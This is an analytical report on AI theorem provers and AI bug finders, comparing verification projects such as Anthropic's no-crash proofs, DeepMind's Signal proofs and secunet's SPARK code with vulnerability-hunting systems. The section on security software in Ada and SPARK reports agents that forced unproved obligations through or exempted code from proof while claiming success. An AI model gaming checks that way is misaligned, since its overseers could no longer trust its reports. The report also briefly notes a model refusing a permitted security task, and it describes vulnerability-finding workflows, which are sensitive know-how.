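Inaccurate formal models do much less harm to bug finding than to proof. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits in Lean and sometimes TLA+. Tolmach and Klaus report that a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes, which fixed bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the order in which simultaneous tasks finish). They accept that the bugs are real but say that such a run does not establish whether the code is correct. A bug hunter can test every suspected bug on the real program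 and discard the false ones. This testing doesn't provide a guarantee, because a formal model that omits an error path will raise no suspicion about it. AI systems may therefore become useful for finding bugs through attempted proofs well before anyone should rely on their proofs.

### Three cases from before AI provers

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity over a network. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob. Bob replies with her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Alice sends Bob's number back, encrypted for Bob. Only Alice could have read that number, so Bob concludes that he is talking to her.

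A formal analysis from 1989 supported the protocol, but it assumed the participants were honest. In 1995 Gavin Lowe described an attack by a dishonest participant, Mallory. Alice starts an ordinary conversation with Mallory, who decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read this reply but forwards it to Alice, who takes it for Mallory's answer. She decrypts it and sends Bob's number to Mallory, who passes it to Bob. Bob then believes Alice has contacted him. In 1996 Lowe showed that a model checker could find this attack automatically, and that including Bob's name in the second message prevents it.

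The protocol had been public for 17 years. The earlier analysis had made a faulty assumption, and once Lowe dropped it, the counterexample was a complete attack that listed every message the attacker has to send. This happens because a security protocol's specification describes an attacker, so any run that violates it is something an attacker could do. A run that violates a memory safety specification may only be a crash, because that specification doesn't describe an attacker.

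One invariant that failed was in TimSort, a sorting algorithm that Java, Android and Python used in their standard libraries. It divides the data into runs that are already in order, keeps a list of their lengths and merges neighbouring runs as it goes. The programmers intended every length in the list to be greater than the next two added together. Lengths that grow this fast keep the list short, and Java reserved at most 40 places for it.

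In 2015 Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to prove with KeY, a verifier for Java, that the program preserves this condition, and found that it doesn't. Suppose the run lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of length 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the runs of 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then checks only the last three and stops, because 80 is greater than 45 + 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, which violates the condition. The researchers used this to construct an array of about 67 million elements that made Java's sort fail with an error. They also proved a repaired version correct.

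Java checks every access to an array, so the program stopped instead of writing outside the list. An attacker who could supply such an array could crash a program but not take it over. Java's maintainers kept the faulty check and reserved more places in the list. In 2018 Nicolas Auger and colleagues showed that the longer list was still too short. An attempt to prove the enlarged version correct would have revealed this.

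In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a correctness proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Testing and use had revealed 16 defects before the verification began in earnest, and the verification revealed another 144. The team wanted to prove the kernel correct and had no interest in attacking it, but they had to find its bugs to finish the proof.

### Anthropic and Theorem turn tests into theorems

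The proof of seL4 took experts years. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic published the results of a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved theorems about ordinary open-source libraries. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks, did the work. The team begins its summary by claiming that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, and proposes proof as a better defence than the usual ones.

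The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes widely used open-source software. Its tests are small programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to a library through an entry point. Each run checks that the program does not crash on one input. Claude turned this check into a theorem about every input under 64 MB. A fuzzer could never try all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the theorems concern whether the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers add to stop the code when something supposedly impossible has happened).

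Starting from fuzz tests made it much easier to choose a specification. Whoever wrote the test had already decided that the library should cope with arbitrary bytes, so Claude had little room to dismiss a failing input as one the library need not handle. Using fuzz tests also limited what the proofs guarantee. An image decoder that turned every picture black would satisfy the theorem as long as it exited normally.

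Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, about two per library, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V processors rather than source code, so a compiler mistake can't invalidate them. But most phones and personal computers have other processors and run differently compiled copies of these libraries, which the proofs don't cover.

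The project also found bugs. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language account based on other press coverage, puts the number in the hundreds and gives five examples:

- During decompression, a counter could drop below zero and cause a write out of bounds. The small decompressor above has the same kind of flaw.
- An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, on a machine with more than 2 GB of memory to give it.
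- A program could read out of bounds if it performed operations on open files in a particular order.
- The widely used XML parser libexpat had a vulnerability.
- A logic error made it possible to get around a restriction on loading files.

Years of fuzzing can miss a bug like the one in the image decoder because fuzzers usually keep their inputs small, so that they can run more of them, and limit how much memory a test may use. A proof about all inputs under 64 MB must also cover the large ones, which take no longer to reason about than the small ones. The last example is harder to explain. A program that loads a forbidden file may well exit normally, so a no-crash theorem would not necessarily expose the error. Claude may have noticed the error while reading the code for the proof.

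These bugs differ greatly in their value to an attacker. An out-of-bounds write during decompression could be very useful against a program that accepts compressed files from strangers, but the image decoder's bug would be useless against a website that refuses pictures above 10 MB. RBC-Ukraine describes no exploit for any of the five, which is to be expected because an exploit would not have helped finish the proofs. Claude repaired the bugs and proved the corrected software safe.

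The proofs are enormous. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines of Rocq, an average of more than four million for each entry point. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic expects the cost of verifying critical components to fall considerably as models improve and new proofs reuse parts of old ones. So far, the proofs rely on a simulated version of Linux and cover only programs that do one thing at a time and contain all their library code in a single file. They don't cover race conditions between simultaneous tasks, such as those found in Cherny's experiment.

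OSS-Fuzz had already tested these libraries, so the bugs are good evidence that attempted proofs find flaws that fuzzing misses. They are weaker evidence on whether the two skills can be separated, because Claude is a general-purpose model and, by the team's own account, AI can already find bugs without proving anything. Claude might have found some of the hundreds of bugs if the team had simply asked it to look for them. The project also cannot show how a model trained only to write proofs would have performed. It does show that a developer who asks a capable general model to prove existing code safe should expect a list of bugs along with the proofs.

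### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used a group of AI agents to prove properties of libsignal, whose code experts had already examined closely. Libsignal is the reference implementation of the encryption protocol used by the messaging apps Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages.

The properties are much more demanding than not crashing. One is forward secrecy, which means somebody who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation becomes private again some time after an attacker loses access to a device. The proofs also cover authentication and the secrecy of the first exchange, in which two phones agree on a shared key. For each property, the specification must describe what an attacker can do, as in Lowe's case.

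People and AI agents wrote the specifications together in Lean, and experts reviewed every one. The agents then searched for proofs without supervision, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's core checked it against the approved specification. An agent that got stuck therefore could not weaken the theorem without a person's consent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the result contains about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million lines showing that the compiled program behaves accordingly. All of it depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works. The project took four weeks.

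To test whether the system could tell sound code from faulty code, the researchers reintroduced two old, fixed bugs into a separate copy of Signal's code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays an Ars Technica article, says instead that the system identified the flaws and showed that formal verification was impossible while they were present. The first description is more specific. A proof of insecurity rules out the possibility that the prover failed to verify the faulty code only because it lacked a lemma.

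Proving that a protocol is insecure requires showing that some attacker succeeds, and the natural way to do that is to describe the attacker's moves. A prover that can refute claims like those about Signal is therefore closer to producing an attack than one that finds an input that crashes an image decoder. The moves would still be only a mathematical description, and a real attacker would also need other things, such as a position on the network from which to intercept the messages and a target still running the faulty version.

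The test used only two bugs, both already found and fixed, so it is weak evidence of how many unknown bugs the system would catch. UA.News reports that the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the current version of the code the system had verified. Earlier formal work by the Signal Foundation on parts of Signal's code made the new analysis faster. The contrast with the hundreds of bugs in Anthropic's project does not mean that AlphaProof Code is worse at finding bugs, because Signal's code has had unusually careful review. The number of bugs a prover reports is a poor measure of its skill unless we know how many there were to find. Planting known bugs is therefore useful, and a larger set would have made a better test.

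A finished proof can also help a bug hunter by showing where the remaining bugs must be. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that the proofs describe the low-level cryptographic routines only through contracts and assumptions, and cover neither the complete app nor every phone. An attacker who believed the proofs could ignore the verified parts and concentrate on those routines, the rest of the app and the 26,000 trusted lines. The overflow that kirancodes found beneath the verified zlib was also in code the proof did not cover.

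### A flaw in a design that nobody had programmed yet

Category Labs, a company that develops software for the blockchain Monad, found a design bug before the code was written, and presents it as an example of bugs that frontier models miss. The computers that run Monad agree on a list of transactions before they execute them, so they need to know in advance that everyone on the list will be able to pay the processing fees. The company calls this property fee solvency. The design protected it by requiring each account to keep a reserve balance available for fees.

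The company's engineers began work on the proof when the design existed only as a document. They described the design in Rocq and tried to prove fee solvency, and within a few weeks they had found the first flaw, a balance check that covered only the sender of a transaction. Suppose Alice has 10 coins and a transaction waiting whose fee is 4. Bob then sends a transaction that takes 8 coins from her account, with permission she gave earlier. Bob's balance passes the check, but Alice has only 2 coins left when her transaction comes up, so the fee goes unpaid.

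Engineers proving fee solvency can't overlook this, because they have to show that every account on the list can pay. When they reach Bob's transaction, they have to show that Alice's balance is still sufficient, and they have nothing to prove it with. A reviewer of the same document doesn't have to do this and may think only of the sender, as the designers did. This is probably the best argument that proving can reveal bugs a clever reader would miss. However, the example comes from one company's account of its own product. A fair test would give the same AI model equal time to look for bugs with and without writing a proof.

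Nobody could have exploited the flaw at that stage, because there was no program to attack. The first proof applied only to the engineers' model of the design, but they later proved that the C++ function performing the checks is equivalent to that model.

Category Labs could respond to the failed proof by changing the design, which is much easier than changing a library that thousands of programs already use. A prover that can change the code also needs to understand less about bugs. In the decompressor, a prover that is stuck on pairs can insert a line that stops the program whenever room is below 2, and the proof will go through. It doesn't need to construct the file with 33 commands or find out whether some other function already rejects it. If the case could never have occurred, the extra line only slows the program slightly. DeepMind's agents couldn't do this because their task was to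 prove properties of Signal's code as it stood.

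## Proving code that is written to be proved

A system that writes both the program and its proof has less need to study other people's mistakes, because it starts from a description of what the software should do and doesn't have to read an existing codebase. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) calls this task vericoding. Given a description in ordinary language, the system produces a program, a specification and a machine-checkable proof that the program meets the specification. If most secure software were written this way, developers could perhaps manage with an AI that had never learned to look for vulnerabilities.

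The system writes the specification, the code and annotations, which are conditions written into the code, such as invariants, that help the checker prove it correct. Then it runs the checker. If the checker cannot prove a condition, it reports which one and where, and sometimes gives variable values for which the condition fails. The system changes something and runs the checker again. General coding agents could already do this in 2025. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how Claude Code turned about half of an old research paper into Lean by running the build, reading the errors, guessing at the cause and trying again. The expert who supervised it thought he could have done the work faster by hand.

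A prover working on somebody else's library can add annotations or assumptions, or report a bug. An author can also throw the code away.

### Three ways to copy an array

Suppose a program has to copy n bytes from one block of memory to another. A C programmer might write this:

```
while (n > 0) {
    *dst = *src;
    dst = dst + 1;
    src = src + 1;
    n = n - 1;
}
```

Here dst and src are addresses, and the line `*dst = *src` copies one byte from the address src to the address dst. The loop is correct but awkward to prove, because it changes all three variables and keeps no record of where they started. The proof has to give names to the starting values, say D, S and N, and use this invariant:

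0 ≤ n ≤ N, dst = D + (N − n), src = S + (N − n), and the first N − n bytes have been copied.

When the loop runs again, n is at least 1, so dst is at most D + N − 1 and the write is in bounds. The proof also assumes that D has room for N bytes, that N bytes are readable at S, and that the two blocks don't overlap. If the destination began one byte after the source, each pass would overwrite the byte the next pass needed to read, and the destination would fill with copies of the first byte.

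*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) treats this as a general problem: ordinary C idioms often hide the state that the verifier needs. Its system guides the AI towards C code that keeps this state visible. With an index, the copy becomes:

```
for i from 0 to n - 1:
    dst[i] = src[i]
```

Now dst and src don't change, and the loop keeps i between 0 and n − 1, so the reads and writes are in bounds as long as both arrays have at least n slots. To prove that the copy is accurate, the author still needs the invariant that slots 0 to i − 1 already match.

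In SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof, the author can write a single line:

```
dst := src
```

This copies a whole array at once. There is no loop, so the author needs no invariant, and SPARK's rules handle overlap. The checker only has to prove that the arrays have the same length, which is immediate if the caller creates dst with the length of src. The compiler now generates the instructions that copy the bytes, and the proof assumes those instructions are correct.

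An author can remove a bug without understanding it, as with the decompressor in the previous section. If the C loop had tested n ≥ 0 instead of n > 0, it would have copied one byte too many. An author stuck on the proof could delete the loop and write `dst := src` without learning what was wrong. The argument that the two skills can be separated depends largely on this freedom to rewrite the code.

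### How much the freedom helps

Programmers can also choose an algorithm that is easier to verify. *P3* (2026) compares two ways to look up a value in a sorted list. Binary search repeatedly halves the part of the list that could contain the value, and its proof has to keep track of both ends of that part. A linear scan checks each entry in turn and is much easier to verify, but it may take a million steps on a list of a million entries, while binary search takes about 20.

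Of the 29 people interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), five reported rewriting code so that verification would succeed, and one said that the structure of code "helps immensely to verify it". Annotations help too. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes SPARK routines for copying memory that were still correct but whose proofs failed in a newer version of the prover. An AI agent repaired the proofs in about an hour. Ochem, an executive at AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, gives much of the credit to annotations that already explained why the code was correct. Without such annotations, whoever verifies the code has to work out those explanations again.

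*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is the one direct comparison between proving existing code and writing code to be proved. It includes 43 software projects in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. In one test, AI agents received working code and had to prove that it met every specification. In the other, they received the same specifications and had to write the code as well as prove it. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting completed 27 projects when it wrote the code and 25 when the code was supplied. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8 when it wrote the code and 10 when the code was supplied. Across all four configurations tested, the totals were 39 with the agents' own code and 43 with supplied code, so writing the code themselves did not help the agents overall.

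One reason is that the agents hardly used it. They settled on their code early, and when a proof got stuck they kept working on the proof instead of going back to the code. In five cases, however, an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. Across those cases, the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the supplied code.

The comparison also makes existing code look easier to verify than it usually is. Unlike an old C library, the supplied code was already in Lean, and the researchers had reviewed it and corrected the errors they found. An agent therefore rarely had to consider whether a bug was the reason it couldn't finish a proof.

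Simpler code can also introduce a weakness. One of Vero's agents replaced the Hungarian algorithm, a fast method for matching workers to jobs, with a search through every possible matching. With 20 workers and 20 jobs, that means more than two billion billion matchings. An attacker could stall a server running this program with one small request, and a specification that only describes correct answers would not rule out such a program.

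### Security software in Ada and SPARK

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes a much larger attempt to write security software this way. AI agents supervised by Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet wrote encryption routines and software for several network protocols, including TLS, which protects web traffic, and SSH, which is used for logging in to remote computers. The agents ran on GPT-5.5 at first and later on Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp gave strategic hints and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

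The checker, GNATprove, divides the work into proof obligations, which are small conditions such as "this index lies within the array", and passes them to solvers. The collection has 77,700 lines of code and 49,280 obligations, all of them proved. A person wrote one component, a table for looking up values by key, with 1,800 lines and 5,039 obligations. The agents wrote the other lines, about 75,900.

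For most of this code, the agents proved only that it has no run-time errors, such as out-of-bounds accesses, arithmetic overflows or reads of memory the program has not yet filled. These proofs rule out the kinds of bug in this report's small examples. The agents also proved that some of the simpler encryption and hashing routines and the certificate parser compute the right result. None of the protocols has a proof of security like the one AlphaProof Code produced for Signal.

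Two encryption schemes and the SSH prototype together took only about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros in AI model fees. FrodoKEM, one of the schemes, took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable version. Philipp describes this single comparison as illustrative only.

Some defects got past the proofs:

- FrodoKEM comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct for the smallest size and wrong for the larger ones. Tests with published answers for the larger sizes revealed the mistake.
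- In SSH, both computers derive their keys by hashing several values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them. The opening exchange with a standard SSH program succeeded, but the first encrypted message came out garbled.
- A routine can compute the right answer and still reveal its secret key through the time it takes. Proofs of correct output cannot detect this, so Philipp added separate timing tests.

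The agents needed no skill at attack to correct the FrodoKEM and SSH mistakes, because comparison with the published standard or with another program exposed those mistakes. Someone has to know that attackers measure timing, however, before anyone will think to test for it. In this project, that knowledge came from the supervisor and existing tools. Choosing what to prove therefore requires knowledge of attacks, but someone other than the prover can supply it.

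The agents also cheated. When one agent could not prove some obligations for another encryption scheme, it used a command that makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, an agent marked code as exempt from proof instead. Both commands are ordinary features with legitimate uses, so misusing them is poor evidence of an ability to exploit vulnerabilities.

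### The CLEVER exercises

*CLEVER* (2025) sets much smaller tasks. Its 161 short programming exercises include finding the second-smallest number in a list and checking that a date has the right format. For each exercise, the AI must write a specification in Lean, prove it equivalent to a reference specification, write a program and prove the program correct. In 2025, the best systems completed all four steps for one of the 161 exercises.

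*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with newer models that could run Lean and read its errors. The models first wrote programs for the reference specifications. Of the 78 exercises with no defect in the specification or other fixed parts of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a program with an accepted proof for 70 (89.7%) and GPT-5.4 for 72 (92.3%). When Claude could write its own specification, it completed 151 of 157 exercises (96.2%). Four more exercises, not counted in the 157, had defects that no solution could repair. One of them would require a proof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem. These figures come from the paper's November 2026 revision. The original version, *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, reported 87.5% and 98.1%.

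The end-to-end figure depends on a judgement that Claude's own specifications matched the exercises, which the paper calls "arguably valid". The tasks are also tiny compared with the 3,800-line SSH prototype, and half of Claude's proof attempts took less than seven minutes. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested models on a version of CLEVER with loops and changing variables, which is closer to ordinary software. The older Claude 4.5 Opus solved 62.1% of it. Both the models and the format differ, so we can't tell from the gap how much harder such code is to prove.

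Sosso and colleagues count seven errors in Claude's own programs, including off-by-one mistakes and loops that stopped after a fixed number of passes when a large input would need more. In each case, Claude had to recognise that the program was at fault, not the proof.

### Diagnosis in the repair step

The repair step in vericoding looks similar to working on a stuck proof about existing code. Philipp's agents have instructions to classify every unproved check as a real bug, a missing contract (a stated condition on a function's inputs or results), a weak invariant, a missing statement about what the code leaves unchanged, or a limitation of the prover. So even the code's author has to consider that the code may be wrong.

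However, this diagnosis is easier than the one in the previous section, because the author knows what the code is for and the checker has already found the condition that fails. GNATprove often supplies a counterexample as well, so the solver may do the part of the work that most resembles bug finding. The agent then tries simple repairs, such as narrowing a variable's range, before harder ones.

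Yet the agents in the CLEVER study also found many faults that were not their own. Sosso and colleagues conclude that 80 of the 161 reference specifications contain errors, and the benchmark's creators accepted each finding. One specification, for a function that computes the remainder after division by p, made "p is positive" a condition on the result instead of an assumption about the input, so no program can satisfy it when p is 0. In earlier experiments, where the models only had to prove finished programs correct, they also found errors in the programs.

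One of these programs was meant to find where a polynomial equals zero using Newton's method, which improves a guess by following the slope of the curve. Claude Code pointed out that for x³ − 2x + 2, the guess 0 leads to 1 and the guess 1 leads back to 0, so the program never gets any closer. Claude Code replaced the method with bisection, which keeps halving an interval that contains the answer. The model found a failing input for somebody else's code and then chose an algorithm that was easier to prove, so in this case at least, the two skills appeared together.

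Claude found most of the faulty specifications by comparing them with its own, though. Its attempts to write and prove a program revealed a fault in only 44 of the 81 flawed exercises (the 80 specifications and one faulty helper function). For another 34, it wrote a program and proved it correct despite the flaw. This is possible because an author can adapt the program to the mistake. For example, one specification required the smallest prime in a list when the exercise called for the largest. A program that returns the smallest would satisfy that specification. If the program had already been written to return the largest, the proof would have failed and exposed the contradiction. The freedom to write the code therefore reduces the need to find faults, but it also lets some of them remain.

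None of these experiments used a model known to be poor at finding bugs. They show that the task may not demand much bug-finding skill, but not that a model without that skill could do it. Sosso and colleagues also tried Kimina-Prover, a model specialised in formal proof. It proved 7 of 32 sound CLEVER programs, while Claude Code proved 31. However, Kimina-Prover had only one attempt at each proof and could not use Lean's error messages to correct it.

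### Replacing software that people already use

Vericoding can make existing systems safer only if its output replaces existing code. One way to write a replacement is to use the old code as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), an agent writes a faster version of a function and proves that both versions give the same result for every input. Nobody has to work out what the function is for, but the new version must reproduce every wrong answer the old one gives.

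An engineer who wants to remove the faults has to decide where the two versions should differ. The length check from earlier in this report, off + len ≤ cap, and its repair disagree on exactly those pairs of numbers that pass the old check and cause a write past the end of the block. A solver that looks for a disagreement will therefore return an input that breaks the old program. Anyone who tries to prove the two versions equivalent will discover the vulnerability in the original, which many computers may still be running.

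Some faults also have to stay because users depend on them. For example, users of an old image decoder may have thousands of slightly damaged files that it accepts even though they violate the official format. A replacement written from the official format would be provably correct but would reject those files. To avoid this, the author has to study how the old decoder treats malformed input, which an attacker would also study.

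Much old code will remain in use whatever provers can do. One person interviewed for *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* said that engineering teams refused automatically generated code because "No human would write this." New code also depends on old code. Philipp's agents took random numbers from Linux and left the handling of network connections outside the proof. The alternative for such foundations is to prove the existing code, as the AI agents in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) set out to do for the operating-system kernel xv6.

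The case for separability is therefore good for small new components. A system that writes one has to understand why its own short function fails a condition that the checker has flagged. Searching a large unfamiliar codebase for vulnerabilities requires deciding where to look, inferring what undocumented code guarantees and finding out whether outside input can reach the flaw. A system could be good at the first task without being able to do the second. The difference is likely to shrink as new projects grow. When agents wrote their own code for Vero, they proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no supporting lemmas, but only 50.6% of those that needed a chain of four or more. The failures mostly involved properties that depend on many parts of a project at once. A system that could write an entire operating system and prove it correct would have to be good at reasoning about such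 properties, even if it had never read anybody else's code.

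## Finding vulnerabilities without proofs

A good bug finder doesn't always need to be good at proving, even if a good prover of existing code has to be good at finding bugs. Fuzzers, for example, find vulnerabilities but can't prove anything. But fuzzers miss many flaws that a careful reader of the code might suspect, and AI bug finders now catch some of these. Unlike fuzzers, AI bug finders reason about code, so it is less obvious that they could manage without a prover's skills.

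An AI bug finder typically works like this:

1. Choose the files most likely to contain a flaw, such as those that handle data from the internet.
2. Read a file and form a suspicion about a particular line or function.
3. Trace how data from outside could reach that point.
4. Build an input that should trigger the flaw.
5. Run the program on it, and change the input if nothing goes wrong.
6. Keep the inputs that make the program fail, and drop the other suspicions.

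*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it at first gave only to selected partners. The model rated every file from 1 to 5. Anthropic then gave the highest-rated files to separate copies of the model and essentially asked them to find a security vulnerability. Another copy read their reports and discarded the trivial ones.

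One flaw the model found was in FFmpeg, a widely used library for decoding video. A common video format divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table that records which slice owns each block of the picture. Each entry has 16 bits and starts at the largest possible value, 65,535, which means "no slice yet". The slice counter, however, has 32 bits and no upper limit. This is harmless in ordinary frames, which have only a handful of slices. But if an attacker creates a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last one is number 65,535. FFmpeg then mistakes empty entries for blocks of that slice and writes out of bounds. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed the flaw for 16 years.

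A prover would need to show that slice numbers stay below 65,535, and would fail because nothing in the code enforces that limit. The bug finder also has to notice that the two sizes don't match, but then needs only one bad frame and can ignore the rest of the decoder.

### What replaces the proof

The main alternative to proving that a bug exists is to run the program. A sanitizer reports an invalid memory access even if the bug finder misunderstood its cause or reasoned incorrectly when choosing the input. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 such bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, sent to the makers of the Firefox browser were real.

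Bug finders can also draw on past flaws they remember. Programmers make the same mistakes in many programs, and a language model has seen many examples in training. Someone who remembers that a size can wrap around to a small number has a reason to check every multiplication that computes the size of a memory request. Provers reuse knowledge too, but a proof about a new program often needs an invariant that nobody has written before.

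Finally, a bug finder can miss some bugs and still succeed. Carlini and colleagues ran their search about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total, and got several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. A prover can also make many attempts, because the checker rejects the bad ones. But it must eventually succeed on every part of the program, whereas a bug finder can give up on a difficult function and try another.

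### Heelan's experiment with o3

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes an early case from 2025 in which o3 could not run anything. He had found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program releases a block of memory and later uses it again, when it may already hold something else. To find it, a reader of the code has to work out how to trigger the release, notice that the program sometimes fails to replace the released data, and find other code that still uses it.

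Heelan gave OpenAI's model o3 about 3,300 lines of code and told it to look for this type of flaw. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no bug 66 times and made a false report 28 times. (These counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly wrong.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it 3 times and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did. If each run has an 8% chance, independently of the others, 50 runs will find the flaw about 98% of the time, though somebody then has to sort through the reports. No one would accept a prover that was right in 8% of runs unless a checker could pick out those runs.

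When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, but another of its reports described a flaw he hadn't known about. When a client logs off, the server releases its record of the user, even though a second connection in the same session may still be using that record. Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

Heelan also learned from the new report that his own repair for the first flaw was inadequate. He had proposed erasing the address of the released record, but a second connection could still use the record before the program erased the address. Some of o3's reports suggested the same repair, and others described the problem with it. Finding the flaw required only one harmful order of events, but showing that a repair works requires ruling out all of them. Checking a repair is the part of the job that most resembles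 verification, and Heelan made a mistake in it despite being an expert at finding vulnerabilities.

### Revelio

Later systems could also run the program. *REVELIO* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) divides the work between two models. A cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads every source file and proposes suspected memory flaws. A stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tries to write inputs that trigger the most promising of these, and must supply them through one of the project's existing entry points. The system reports a flaw only if a sanitizer detects it in an independent rerun of the input.

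Revelio also checks automatically whether functions test their arguments, for instance against the size of an array, but the results only serve as hints for the models. Hou and colleagues chose not to try to prove code safe or unsafe because that would take too much computation. Revelio also drops suspicions that depend on other code misusing an internal function, which a prover can't do.

The researchers first tried Revelio on seven projects that OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing for five to eight years. It found 19 new memory flaws for about $300 in total, typically taking about an hour per project. Maintainers fixed ten of them within about two weeks. One flaw had been in OpenEXR, an image library, for ten years. To trigger it, a file needs a text entry longer than 255 bytes followed by one shorter than two bytes, and must also pass several earlier checks. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random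 rarely produces a file that meets all these conditions, but a model that has read the code can write one directly.

The researchers then compared Revelio with three general coding agents on 100 projects from CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Each project had one known memory flaw, but the systems could find others. The last column is the cost per vulnerability multiplied by the number found.

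| System and model | Vulnerabilities found | Known flaws found | False alarms | Cost per vulnerability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 175 | 69% | 0% | $9.10 | about $1,590 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 55 | 53% | 49% | $16.20 | about $890 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 39 | 39% | 60% | $8.96 | about $350 |
| Sorcar, Opus 4.7 | 31 | 31% | 28% | $6.27 | about $190 |

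The cheaper models in a fixed procedure found more than three times as many vulnerabilities as the best of the stronger general agents, but Revelio cost more in total, and some of the Claude Code results came from the older Opus 4.6 because Opus 4.7 refused the task. To save money, the researchers also told every system which file contained the known flaw, so the 69% doesn't measure the ability to search a whole project. Revelio raised no false alarms because it reports only faults that a sanitizer confirms, but a confirmed fault may still be harmless. In the seven-project trial, the researchers didn't count 16 confirmed crashes as vulnerabilities because crashes of that type seldom matter for security.

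A smaller experiment suggests that spending doesn't explain the whole difference. Using Sonnet 4.6 throughout, the researchers found 6 vulnerabilities with a simple instruction, at a total cost of about $100, and 14 with the full Revelio procedure, at about $118. The procedure therefore more than doubled the number found without making the model better at reasoning or teaching it to prove anything.

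### The Mythos Preview scan

Anthropic has used Mythos Preview on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by 22 May 2026 and produced 23,019 findings. The company's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls these findings "candidates" and counts every distinct crash or suspicion before anyone has assessed it, so the total is not a count of vulnerabilities.

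Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of the candidates and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. According to the article, the company Echo warned that these 1,900 were probably not a random sample. Anthropic says it prioritises the most serious findings for review, and those may also be the clearest. The confirmed flaws are only 7.5% of all candidates. The share of candidates that are real flaws is probably much higher, but the published figures don't show how much higher.

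The model was less reliable at judging how serious the flaws were. Anthropic reports that reviewers assessed 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real, but only 1,094 to be high or critical. Help Net Security looked at 27 flaws listed in the standard public catalogue and found that the model's rating differed from the final one for 14. The model had rated 13 of these too high, and only one of its eight "critical" ratings was kept. For example, it gave the highest rating to a flaw in Temporal Server, but the maintainers rated the flaw low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Carlini and colleagues had earlier reported that the model and expert reviewers agreed exactly in 89% of 198 cases. The samples differ, and a reviewer who reads the code may know less than a maintainer about how people run the program.

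Few of the flaws have been repaired so far. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports to 281 projects, and 97 flaws had been repaired, according to the company's count quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects and knew of 629 repairs (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the small number of repairs in the first count suspicious and objected that outsiders can't check the data. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to review reports and write repairs. This is plausible because most maintainers of open-source software are volunteers, but Schneier's objection about the data is fair.

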